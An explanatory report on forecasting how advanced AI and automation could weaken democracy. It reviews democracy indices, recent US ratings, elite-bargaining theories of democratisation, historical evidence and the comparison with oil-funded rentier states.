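# Forecasting how advanced AI could affect democracy and the risk of authoritarian rule

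## What democratic backsliding is and how it is measured

Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of a democracy, usually led by its own elected government. Some scholars think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make it more common. AI might take over the work that gives citizens leverage over their rulers, disrupt jobs and incomes, and make surveillance, propaganda and force cheaper for governments. Others expect rich democracies to adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies, or expect AI to strengthen citizens. Forecasts on either side depend on how decline is defined and who measures it, and political scientists disagree about both.

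### Regime types and the ways democracies decline

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the world's countries into four types, from most to least democratic: liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. It is the yearly report of the institute behind Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project run from Gothenburg, Sweden. In an electoral democracy, voters choose their leaders in free and fair elections with broad voting rights, parties can form and compete, and speech, the media and civil society are free enough to keep the contest reasonably level. A liberal democracy is an electoral democracy in which courts, legislatures and civil rights also constrain the government. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the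 executive.

A government can badly damage courts and legislatures while elections stay free. The country is then still a democracy, but no longer a liberal democracy, which is roughly the position of the United States in V-Dem's current data.

A coup is the illegal overthrow of a government or constitution, often by a small group of officers or politicians who then take executive power. Mali had one in 2012, after years of democratic progress. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the country fell that year from Free directly to Not Free, skipping the middle category, Partly Free. Two more coups followed in 2020 and 2021, and in 2025 the military regime dissolved every political party.

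Democratic breakdown is the point at which a country stops qualifying as an electoral democracy. It can happen through a coup or, as in Benin, without one. Benin's voters elected Patrice Talon president in 2016 in relatively free and fair elections, and Nord and colleagues date the breakdown to 2019, when he was still in office.

Backsliding does not always end in democratic breakdown. Poland began backsliding in 2015 under the Law and Justice party, but it was still classified as a democracy throughout, and an election in 2023 replaced that government with a broad coalition under Donald Tusk. Poland has not fully recovered, since its democracy score at the end of 2025 was still below its 2015 level and some of the old government's actions have proved hard to undo.

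Authoritarian drift is backsliding that accumulates in small steps over years, with no single moment of rupture. Hungary is the standard case. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party took office in 2010 in what was then a liberal democracy. According to Freedom House, gerrymandered constituencies and a skewed allocation of votes helped Fidesz in the 2014 election, and its supermajority then let it rewrite laws and the constitution at the expense of independent institutions. Nord and colleagues have classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, but nothing happened in 2018 comparable to soldiers seizing a capital. A slowly falling score crossed a line. (All these ratings describe Hungary at the end of 2025, before its election of April 2026.)

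Forecasters have to specify which of these events they are predicting. Poland, for example, experienced backsliding but not breakdown, so a prediction of breakdown there would have been wrong even though its democracy did weaken.

### How the indices produce their scores

V-Dem begins with several hundred questions about a country, such as how far the government tries to censor the media or whether state officials follow rules impartially. Researchers and others who know the country well answer most of them, usually with five or more people per question. Many of these questions use a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem combines the answers to each question into an estimate with a range of uncertainty, then combines the estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers clean elections, suffrage, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The Liberal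 Democracy Index adds legislative and judicial constraints on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law.

To produce its headline findings, V-Dem uses cut-off points on the indices to sort countries into the four regime types. It also identifies "episodes" of change by tracking yearly movements of more than 0.01 on the Electoral Democracy Index and counting an episode once they add up to more than 0.1. V-Dem calls downward episodes autocratization, a broader term than backsliding because it includes dictatorships that become harsher.

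Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, uses a simpler calculation. It gives each of 195 countries and 13 territories 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100 points, 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The two totals count equally in deciding whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Pew Research Center notes that these ratings are based on the views of local experts. The scores are meant to measure the rights people have in practice, so insurgent groups as well as governments can lower a country's score.

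Polity, an older dataset, relies more on written coding rules. Its coders classify how a country selects its chief executive, what limits that executive faces, and how open political competition is. They award up to 10 points for democratic features and subtract up to 10 for autocratic ones, so scores range from −10 to +10. Researchers commonly treat countries that score +6 or above as democratic. Polity does not measure civil liberties directly, so a government that harasses newspapers but does not change the formal rules of competition may lose few or no points.

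How much democratic backsliding appears in the data depends on which index is used. In a November 2023 talk summarised in Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, UCLA political scientist Daniel Treisman said that the share of countries that were democracies was at an all-time high on Polity's data and had at worst levelled off on V-Dem's. V-Dem and Freedom House had both downgraded countries in recent years, he said, but their lists of downgraded countries did not match well. The two indices still disagree, with V-Dem classifying Hungary and India as autocracies and Freedom House rating both Partly Free.

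### The 2026 results

Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Of the democracies, 31 are liberal, down from a peak of 45 in 2009. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies. Forty-four countries were in an episode of autocratization, while 18 were democratizing. Of the 44, 16 were already autocracies when the decline began and 28 were democracies, 15 of which are no longer democracies.

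Freedom House reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the twentieth consecutive year, with scores falling in 54 countries and rising in 35. Most established democracies survived between 2005 and 2025. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout, and the share of countries rated Free fell only from 46% to 45%. Partial democracies often failed, and the share of countries rated Partly Free fell from 30% to 25% while the share rated Not Free rose from 24% to 30%.

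The most quoted claim in the V-Dem report is that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. That figure weights countries by population, so India and the United States strongly affect it. When every country is weighted equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, about 10% below its 2012 peak. The report defends population weighting on the ground that democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people have it.

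In a commentary printed at the back of the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators (Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell) stand by the data but call some of the conclusions overstated. They point out that the average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 during 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. They also call the cut-offs between regime types arbitrary. Allowing for measurement error, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

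The equal-weighted figures are more useful for forecasting. A population-weighted world average changes mainly when India's score changes, so it is little help in predicting whether Canada or Chile will be a democracy in 2050.

### The United States

Both organisations lowered the American score for 2025, and both still rate the country a democracy.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Standing at the end of 2025 |
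|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 51st of 179; below the line for liberal democracies |
| V-Dem, Electoral Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 46th of 179; an electoral democracy |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | Free |

The country's fall on the Liberal Democracy Index is its largest since the series began in 1789. Among more than 25,000 yearly country scores in the data, there are only 36 bigger one-year drops. The 2025 score is uncertain, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62, but even the top of that range is far below 0.75.

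Nord and colleagues find that Congress's ability to check the president weakened most, with their score for legislative constraints falling from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. They note that the administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved and dismissed independent inspectors general at at least 17 agencies. They also note that the president signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them minor. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, which they attribute to lawsuits and regulatory threats against news organisations and to pressure on universities. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

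Freedom House gives overlapping reasons but considers more of the problems long-standing. It cites worsening gridlock in Congress, including the longest government shutdown in the country's history, the executive's growing claims to unilateral power, several years of rising threats and reprisals for political speech, government efforts to punish non-citizens for peaceful expression, and weaker safeguards against corruption. The score is the country's lowest since the 0-to-100 scale began in 2002. Freedom House says the 12-point decline over two decades occurred under presidents of both parties.

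Freedom House and V-Dem both show American democracy declining, but they differ widely on the size of the decline. Freedom House lowered the scores of the United States and Bulgaria by three points each. On V-Dem's liberal index, the American decline was about three times as large as the next largest in any country. Part of the difference must come from how the indices are built. A three-point drop can mean a one-step decline on three of Freedom House's 25 indicators, while V-Dem's liberal index has whole components for the checks on executive power that changed most in 2025. Any estimate of how far American democracy has declined therefore depends on the index used.

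V-Dem re-scores the conduct of elections only in election years, so its 2025 US figures still reflect the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. The next edition will include the midterm elections of November 2026, in which the opposition Democrats won both houses of Congress, as the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026) recorded in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

### Do objective indicators show the same decline?

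Scores based on expert judgement can fall because the experts have become gloomier, even when nothing has changed in the countries they rate. In 2023, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tried to avoid this problem by looking at things anyone can count. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (Treisman, 2024) summarises their findings. Incumbents around the world lose elections about as often as they used to, and their winning margins have not grown. Governments let opposition parties compete about as often as they did 10 or 20 years ago. Leaders have not become better at evading term limits. The number of journalists in prison has risen sharply since the mid-2000s, but fewer are murdered for their work.

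Treisman sides with them and asks why so many people believe otherwise. He offers three hypotheses, though he has no evidence for them. People judge an event likely when they can picture it easily, and a coup or a stolen election is easier to picture than ordinary legislative muddle. People also reverse conditional probabilities. Most throat-cancer patients have a persistent cough, but most people with a persistent cough do not have throat cancer. Similarly, many countries show the "warning signs" that preceded past collapses without collapsing. Finally, bad news holds attention better than good news. Treisman does have a precedent for excessive pessimism. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel warned that democracy might prove a brief accident of history, and over the next ten years the number of democracies rose by 35.

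One objection to the sceptical case is that Little and Meng count the wrong things. An elected leader in the Hungarian style keeps holding elections and lets the opposition run, but weakens democracy through district boundaries, friendly media owners and loyal judges. Treisman partly concedes this, accepting that civil rights may have eroded in ways that are hard to measure. But if such methods were spreading widely and working, incumbents should by now be losing less often, and on the global average they are not. Still, a dozen countries could follow Hungary without much changing the worldwide rate at which incumbents lose.

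V-Dem requires several independent experts to rate each question, which limits the effect of one expert's unusual judgment but not of optimism or pessimism that they all share. Following the same news coverage as the general public could give them such a shared bias.

Looking at the index's components separately gives better evidence. The commentary by the four V-Dem investigators does not mention Little and Meng, but it bears directly on their argument. Where elections still take place, the experts' average rating of how clean they are has stayed flat over the past decade. Freedom of expression and freedom of association have fallen, and more recently so has the share of rule by elected officials, largely because of coups in the Sahel and parts of Asia. The experts' ratings of elections therefore roughly agree with measures based on countable facts. This is evidence against the theory that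 experts have simply become more pessimistic, since general pessimism ought to have lowered the election ratings too. The main disagreement is about freedoms and checks on power, where countable facts are scarce and ratings depend mostly on judgement.

In the United States, the president's party lost Congress in 2026, so a measure based on whether incumbents lose elections shows no problem. But that measure doesn't capture that Congress stopped investigating the executive in 2025. This fits fairly well with Treisman's own position. According to Stanford's account of his 2023 talk, he said an American breakdown was extremely unlikely, given the country's income and long democratic experience, but that erosion in the quality of its democracy was quite plausible.

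Little and Meng's finding rules out a general collapse of electoral competition, but it is much weaker evidence that courts, legislatures and the press are as strong as before.

### Partial and full automation

*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) distinguishes two futures for work that arguments about AI and democracy often conflate. In the first, which the political scientist Carles Boix calls "quasi-automation" and which is more usually called partial automation, AI replaces all labour except very highly skilled occupations. The economic divide is then between owners of capital and highly skilled workers, on one side, and everyone else. Under full automation, machines do all production more cheaply than people, no firm needs to employ anyone, and the divide is between those who own capital and those who do not. Boix thought partial automation more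 likely and declined to say when it might arrive.

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Agents still fall short of professionals on most of the projects, and the test covers only work done at a computer, so partial automation has not arrived. But the gap is closing much faster than it was when Boix wrote.

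### Routes from AI to weaker democracy

In Boix's account of why democracy survives, a group accepts elections, including the risk of losing them, when D > A − C. Here D is what the group expects to get under democracy, A is what it expects to get under an authoritarian regime of its own liking, and C is what it would lose by imposing that regime. AI could change each of the three terms, so the account gives a way to organise the arguments about AI and democracy.

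**Lost bargaining power.** Citizens have bargaining power when rulers need their work, taxes, service or consent. If machines supply the work and the revenue, a strike or a tax revolt hurts rulers less, and C falls. The indices would be slow to reflect this loss because they measure rights and institutions, not the bargaining power that supports them.

**Economic grievance.** Partial automation could leave many people unemployed or badly paid. Boix argues that greater inequality raises the demand for redistribution, so the rich expect less from democracy and D falls for them. People who lose their livelihoods may also turn against the parties and institutions that let it happen. Growth has the opposite effect, since people mind taxes less as they get richer, and Boix expects elections to push governments in advanced democracies to respond. He is more worried about poorer countries, which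 could lose their factories to robots in rich countries.

Better surveillance, more persuasive propaganda and automated force would make it easier for rulers to exclude people from politics, which lowers C directly. The same digital technologies have also helped opposition movements organise and broken large media companies' control of information, so the direction of the effect depends on who uses them better.

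## Citizens' bargaining power and what automation could do to it

At the start of the nineteenth century, small, rich minorities governed Western Europe. Over the next hundred years or so, they gave the vote to much poorer people, who then used it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to poorer men mainly because they feared revolution. If that is right, rulers who no longer had to worry about revolts or strikes would have much less reason to put up with democracy, and several writers think AI could put rulers in that position.

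### Why elites would accept democracy

An elite facing an angry crowd can make a believable promise of future payments by extending the vote, because poorer people can then set the taxes themselves. The elite would give up less by taxing itself and handing out the money while keeping control of the government, but it could stop paying once the crowd had gone home. The crowd knows this, and its chance to revolt may not come again for years, so it has little reason to trust a promise made without the vote.

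The economists Acemoglu and Robinson turn this into a mathematical model with a poor majority and a rich minority. In each period, a revolt is possible with probability *q* and hopeless otherwise. If the poor revolt, they always win, but the revolt destroys some of the country's capital, which here includes people's skills as well as land and machines. The poor share the fraction *μ* that survives. Before the poor decide whether to revolt, the rich can do nothing, tax themselves temporarily, or extend the vote permanently.

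Their equations imply that, if the elite concedes nothing, the poor gain from a revolt when *μ* is larger than the share of capital they already hold. If they hold 40%, for example, they gain from a revolt that destroys half the country's capital and lose from one that destroys two-thirds of it.

Counterintuitively, the elite is more likely to stay in power when the poor have frequent chances to revolt (a high *q*). The poor can then count on the elite having to pay them again soon, so temporary payments are enough to satisfy them. When chances to revolt are rare, temporary payments are not enough and the elite has to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why democracy came to Germany only in 1919, even though the country had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Otto von Bismarck's government had created a welfare state to head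 off revolution.

This model leaves out repression. In later work the two economists let elites use force as well. Arguments about AI usually start from the resulting rule that elites accept democracy when they would lose less from its redistribution than from the repression, strikes and risk of revolt that come with refusing it. Boix's formula in the previous section expresses much the same trade-off.

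### The argument that automation removes the pressure

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews theories of why democracy spread and considers which of the causes would survive large-scale automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even if no AI system rebels and no politician plans a coup. Their arguments about the state share most of the following premises.

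1. Elites accept democracy largely because they need ordinary people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate.
2. AI will do most of these things more cheaply than people can.
3. Refusing democracy will then cost elites less, because strikes stop very little and revolts fail.
4. Accepting democracy will cost them more, because people without wages will vote for larger transfers.
5. Law, habit and belief will not hold elites to democracy once it runs against their interests.

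The claim that elites need people rests mainly on the history of industrialisation. A landowner cannot move an estate, and peasants can easily divide it among themselves. A factory owner can threaten to build elsewhere, and a factory stops working if it is divided up. Voters in industrial countries therefore had less to gain from confiscation, so the rich had less reason to fear them. Von Knebel takes the point about mobile capital from Boix's earlier work, and adds that industrial employers came to need educated workers and governments came to need mass armies. Factories also brought people together in cities, where they could organise, and long supply chains made any stoppage expensive. On this view, democracy spread when it did because industry made it safer for elites to accept and more dangerous for them to refuse.

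Kulveit and colleagues describe how the state depends on people. Governments live on taxes from citizens' work, so they have a reason to keep citizens productive. Soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse orders. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. They call this dependence "implicit" alignment and suspect that it matters more than explicit means of control such as voting. People rarely notice it because no society has ever been without it. AI could take over the work, the enforcement and much of the legal drafting. States would have trouble avoiding this, since a country that insisted on human soldiers and administrators might fall behind its rivals.

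How soon this could happen is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Acemoglu saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, with employment in customer service and manufacturing barely changed. AI's abilities have still grown very fast, as the Remote Labor Index results show. But bargaining power depends on whom employers and governments still need, so a strike can still hurt a firm that has not replaced its staff. Acemoglu's observation is therefore good evidence that most workers still had their leverage in 2026, but weak evidence about whether they will in 2040.

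Partial automation would also leave some people with bargaining power. If rulers still needed engineers and surgeons, they might make concessions to those groups and ignore everyone else. Britain did something similar in 1832, when Parliament gave the vote to much of the middle class. The electorate rose to 813,000, while the other 23 million people still could not vote.

The argument that automation would weaken citizens' bargaining power depends more than it seems to on the claim that revolts will fail. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor gain from a revolt when the share of capital that survives it is larger than the share they already hold, which is mostly their ability to work. If automation makes that ability worthless and their share falls to 5%, they would gain even from a revolt that destroyed 90% of all capital. Full automation would therefore give people far more reason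 to revolt than industrial workers had. For citizens to lose their bargaining power, revolts would have to become hopeless even at the most favorable moment, which depends largely on whether machines can replace soldiers and police. Making revolts rarer would not be enough, because in the model rare threats are the ones that produce democracy.

The theories also disagree about inequality. Von Knebel shares Boix's view that inequality turns the rich against democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a very equal society may never democratise because hardly anyone wants a revolution, while growing inequality makes revolt harder to prevent with concessions. Automation would give the rich more to lose from democracy and make others angrier at its absence. Which effect is stronger depends again on whether the people who are angry can do any harm.

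There are other reasons to expect redistribution to cost owners more. Industrial employers benefited when it paid for schools that educated their workers, but they would get nothing back once they stopped hiring. Voters would also have more reason to ask for redistribution, because taxing a few AI companies would disrupt production less than dividing up thousands of factories, and they might see fortunes made by machines as less deserved than fortunes made by work.

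Von Knebel expects elites to conclude that democracy no longer benefits them and to turn against it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft laws, citizens cannot follow what the government is doing, and their votes have less and less effect. This would be a form of authoritarian drift.

### A worked example

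The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the parts of the theory interact. They do not estimate how likely any outcome is.

Suppose an elite has an income of 100. Under democracy, it gives up 20 in transfers. If it refuses democracy, it loses 20 to repression and strikes and faces a 10% risk of a successful revolt, which would leave it with 1% of the remaining 80. The elite is assumed to have logarithmic utility, so losing half of a large income hurts it as much as losing half of a small one.

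The elite then loses ln(100/80), or 0.22, under democracy. If it refuses democracy, it loses the same 0.22 to repression and strikes, plus 10% of ln(100), or 0.46. This total of 0.68 is the larger loss, so the elite accepts democracy.

Now suppose automation doubles the transfer that voters demand, cuts the cost of repression and strikes to 5, and cuts the risk of revolt to 1%.

| Case | Elite income | Transfer | Repression and strikes | Revolt risk | Cost of democracy | Cost of refusal | Elite's choice |
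|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.68 | Accepts |
| Automated | 100 | 40 | 5 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.10 | Refuses |
| Automated, ten times richer | 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.05 | Narrowly accepts |
| Automated, richer, revolt almost impossible | 1,000 | 40 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.01 | Refuses |

No single change turns the industrial elite against democracy, because refusal still costs the elite more than democracy does. If only the transfer doubles, democracy costs 0.51 and refusal costs 0.68. If only repression and strikes become less costly to the elite, democracy costs 0.22 and refusal costs 0.51. If only the revolt risk falls, democracy costs 0.22 and refusal costs 0.27. The elite refuses democracy if the revolt risk falls and either of the other changes also occurs.

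Growth helps democracy here because an elite with 1,000 barely notices a transfer of 40. This assumes that voters keep asking for 40. If they ask for the same share of the larger income, the transfer is 400, the elite's loss from democracy is again 0.51, and the elite refuses. Acemoglu and Robinson report that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, so voters' demands grew faster than the economy.

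Growth reduces how much leverage citizens need, but it doesn't remove the need for it either. In the automated case, an elite with an income of 100 accepts democracy only if the risk of revolt is about 10% or more. With an income of 1,000, a risk of about 0.8% is enough. But if the risk is zero, the elite chooses between transferring 40 and spending 5 on repression, and it prefers repression however rich it becomes.

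The results depend heavily on how much wealth the elite would lose in a revolt. If it kept half its wealth instead of 1%, the richer elite in the third row would refuse democracy as well. The example also assumes that the elite acts as one selfish person and is perfectly safe under the regime that replaces democracy. Real business owners have to consider that a ruler strong enough to ignore voters can also take their companies.

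### Does history support the theory?

#### The threat of revolution

Britain offers the strongest evidence that elites extended the vote because they feared revolt. There was repeated unrest in the two decades before the 1832 Reform Act, including the Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and the Swing Riots of 1830. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, the House of Commons saw no need for further reform. It extended the vote again in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

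Acemoglu and Robinson use this timing to argue against rival explanations. Educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine for decades, so Enlightenment ideas cannot easily explain why Sweden and Germany democratised so much later than France. Party advantage also explains the 1867 Act poorly. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed it and lost the next election. The loss was predictable because the Act added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong.

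A much larger survey gives the theory less support. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) assesses how well 270 democratisations between 1800 and 2015 fit several theories. The percentages here are averages or ranges across its eight definitions of democratisation. Popular unrest preceded democratisation in 75 to 84% of cases. But only about 5% of cases probably or very probably fitted Acemoglu and Robinson's full account, in which an elite prevents a revolution by granting democracy as a commitment to future redistribution. South Africa in 1994 is the clearest fit, and Britain in 1884 and Sweden in 1917–19 are probable fits.

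Most of the unrest led to democracy in some other way. Often the crowd overthrew the government and its replacement introduced democracy, as in France in 1848. Some protests had nothing to do with redistribution, and some new democracies did not redistribute to the people who had protested. Treisman also cites narrower studies with mixed results. Art found significant evidence that fear of revolution prompted reform in only two of 16 early Western democratisations. Aidt and Jensen found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events elsewhere in Europe, as one would expect if elites were frightened.

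Treisman attributes about 74% of cases to mistakes by rulers who were trying to stay in power. This category is rather broad, since almost any ruler who fell could have done something better. But the low score for Acemoglu and Robinson doesn't depend on it, because that score comes from checking whether each step in their account took place.

This weakens the idea that elites accepted democracy after calmly weighing what they would lose. It is less reassuring about automation, because rulers' mistakes brought them down when other people could take advantage of them. In Bangladesh in 1990, the shooting of several students and a professor set off nationwide demonstrations that ended with the president's arrest. Elsewhere, rulers alienated their own officers, who then removed them. Citizens' ability to cause trouble therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, even where no elite ever bargained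 over it. A ruler with automated police would survive more of these mistakes.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force, mainly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, because gun ownership is a poor measure of how much governments feared revolt. The crowds and strikes that frightened European governments did not depend on privately owned guns.

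#### Mass armies and the vote

Von Knebel puts more weight on war. Governments needed millions of men to fight, and used political rights to recruit them and compensate them for the danger. He cites research showing that most universal suffrage laws in Europe were passed around the time of major wars. Wars also cost money, and people asked for the vote in return for higher taxes.

Treisman finds a few clear examples, such as Italy, which greatly widened its franchise in 1912 while its conscripts were fighting in Libya. But the bargain fits only about 5% of his cases. He also cites a study by Mansfield and Snyder, which looked at 38 cases where democratisation followed a war. The war caused the reforms in only five of them, and in 12 more the evidence was ambiguous or dubious. Przeworski examined 348 extensions of the vote and found little or no statistical evidence that governments used them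 to motivate soldiers.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. The studies von Knebel cites look at suffrage laws, some of which gave women the vote in countries where most men already had it. Treisman counts moves from authoritarian rule towards democracy and deliberately leaves out definitions of democracy that require women's suffrage.

Wars also produced democracy in ways unrelated to rewarding soldiers. Argentina's generals lost power after the Falklands War because defeat had discredited them. Sweden stayed out of the First World War and still had its decisive reform in 1918, when an economic crisis and revolutions abroad alarmed its conservatives. The end of mass armies would probably harm democracy more by leaving rulers with fewer soldiers who could refuse to shoot than by removing citizens' chance to bargain over conscription.

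#### Educated workers

Employers who need skilled workers have a reason to support public schools, and educated workers are harder to replace and easier to organise. But in Britain, schooling expanded after voting rights did. In 1870, three years after the Second Reform Act extended the vote, about 40% of ten-year-olds were in school. By 1900, all of them were. The British case is better evidence that wider voting rights led to more schooling than that demand for educated workers led to wider voting rights.

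In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education came first, under authoritarian governments, and Kulveit and colleagues credit it with helping to produce democracy roughly two generations later. But Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both governments redistributed land early because they feared communism, which kept inequality and unrest low and delayed democracy for decades. Evidently a government can need skilled workers for a long time without giving them a vote. Von Knebel also sees a problem with the theory's logic, because the benefits of schooling take decades to arrive and are spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner has little reason to give up power for them.

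#### Cases the theory fits badly

Acemoglu and Robinson admit that the evidence from the United States is "more mixed", and they leave it out of their four main cases. Because their theory does not explain well how the country became democratic, it is an unreliable guide to how democracy there might end. This is a problem for forecasts about AI, since many of the leading AI companies are American.

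Women's suffrage also fits badly. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never came close to overthrowing the state. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's votes in Britain mostly to changed social attitudes, and say the votes had no major consequences for redistribution from rich to poor. The exception is therefore limited to a case where giving way cost the rich little, and the worry is that it will cost them a lot under automation.

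### Could democracy outlast the conditions that produced it?

Even if fear of revolt created democracy, public expectations and institutions may now sustain it. People in old democracies expect elections and would be outraged to lose them. Parties, courts and newspapers have their own reasons to defend the system. In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson simply assume that elites cannot take the vote back, because they consider it relatively difficult to exclude people again once they have voting rights and parties.

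The end of conscription is a small test of whether democracy depends on mass armies. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote from anyone as a result. This suggests that mass armies were not essential to democracy, but citizens of both countries still worked and paid taxes. Democracy can evidently survive the loss of one of its supports, but full automation would remove several within a short time.

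Elites have also ended democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, note that many Latin American coups aimed to reduce redistribution. Most established democracies have proved much more stable, as Freedom House's figures for the past 20 years show. But von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues, who found that economic development makes a country less likely to start autocratizing but doesn't protect it once the process has begun. They also found that only about a fifth of democracies that start autocratizing avoid breakdown. The habit of democracy may likewise be better at preventing autocratization from starting than at stopping it later.

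Von Knebel answers the objection by arguing that democracies last because they perform well. He cites an estimate that democratisation raises income per person by about 20%, and argues that democracies have also fought wars more successfully and made better use of information than dictatorships. He thinks AI could erode these advantages too, for example by letting a central government process far more information than Soviet planners could. This is speculative, and some of the advantages are uncertain. For example, the studies he cites disagree on whether democracies innovate more.

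Law could help if it came early enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a corporate form so that the law can hold them liable, argues that people will still have the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could tax AI-run companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a vote is worth less when the government has no other reason to care about the voter. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process), largely accepts this worry and argues for passing such laws now, while governments still need their citizens' support. That advice makes sense only if laws can outlast the incentives that produced them. To some extent they can, because repealing a popular benefit means a public fight, but they still need officials and judges who will enforce them against the government.

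*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving citizens a new source of leverage to replace their labour. Each citizen would hold a unique key to a share of the country's computing power, and only that person could activate the share or rent it out. Citizens could then withhold computing power much as workers withhold labour. However, the data centres would still be under some government's control, and a ruler might well be able to reset the keys more easily than force striking workers to use their skills.

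Governments and companies also have some choice about what AI replaces. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) found no conclusive evidence that AI's social harms were imminent or substantial, but warned that they might be hard to reverse. He argued that these harms come from how people develop and use AI, and that they currently do so in ways that empower companies and governments against workers and citizens. He also argued that regulation could redirect research. If he is right, voters can still influence whether machines replace them, as long as they act while politicians have reason to listen.

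### Pensioners and others without economic leverage

Pensioners look like a counterexample to this argument. They cannot strike, few could fight, and much of their income comes from other people's taxes. Yet politicians in rich democracies are wary of cutting pensions.

One reason is that pensioners vote, and in most rich democracies they turn out more than the young. Workers also have a stake in pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so cuts threaten people who can strike. Many pensioners own homes or have savings, and many regard the state pension as something they paid for, which makes a cut look like a broken contract.

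The history of British pensions suggests that allies matter a good deal to people with little bargaining power. Working men gained the vote in stages in 1867 and 1884, and a Liberal government introduced state-funded pensions between 1906 and 1914. The elderly poor could gain pensions without posing a threat themselves, because other people's votes and organisation had already changed whom governments listened to.

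Full automation would put nearly everyone in the pensioner's position and leave no workers as allies. Pensioners today rely on a government that relies on millions of taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government instead collected the wealth produced by AI and handed it out, citizens would lose their economic influence over the state, while the state would gain economic leverage over them. An official could threaten a protester's income, and the protester could not threaten anything comparable in return.

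Pensioners show that people can keep political power without economic leverage of their own, provided they live in a working democracy where others still have some, but we can't infer from their case what would happen if nobody had any. Retired people with savings have an income that does not depend on the government's goodwill from month to month. If most citizens owned shares in AI companies, they would have some of the same independence, though they would still need courts willing to protect those shares from the state.

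## Governments that do not depend on taxing workers: the comparison with oil states

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, such as oil, and taxes its people little. Some governments have done this for decades. Oil sales have at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, Libya and the United Arab Emirates (Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*), and none of these countries is a democracy. Other governments might come to resemble them if they could live on the profits of machines, so research on oil states is some of the best evidence available on how AI could affect democracy.

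### How a rentier state works

Economists call income far above the cost of production a rent. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, most of the price is rent, and a government can collect it with a fairly small workforce.

A government with enough oil revenue can cut taxes or do without them. People who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the government spends its money, and they can't put pressure on it by refusing to pay. Ross bases this argument on the history of England and France, where rulers who wanted more tax faced demands for representation. The government can also give jobs and subsidies to people who might otherwise oppose it, and keep businesses and associations dependent on it. It can spend more on police and soldiers to use against anyone who still objects. During an oil boom in the 1990s, for example, the Republic of Congo's government built up its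 armed forces and trained a special presidential guard.

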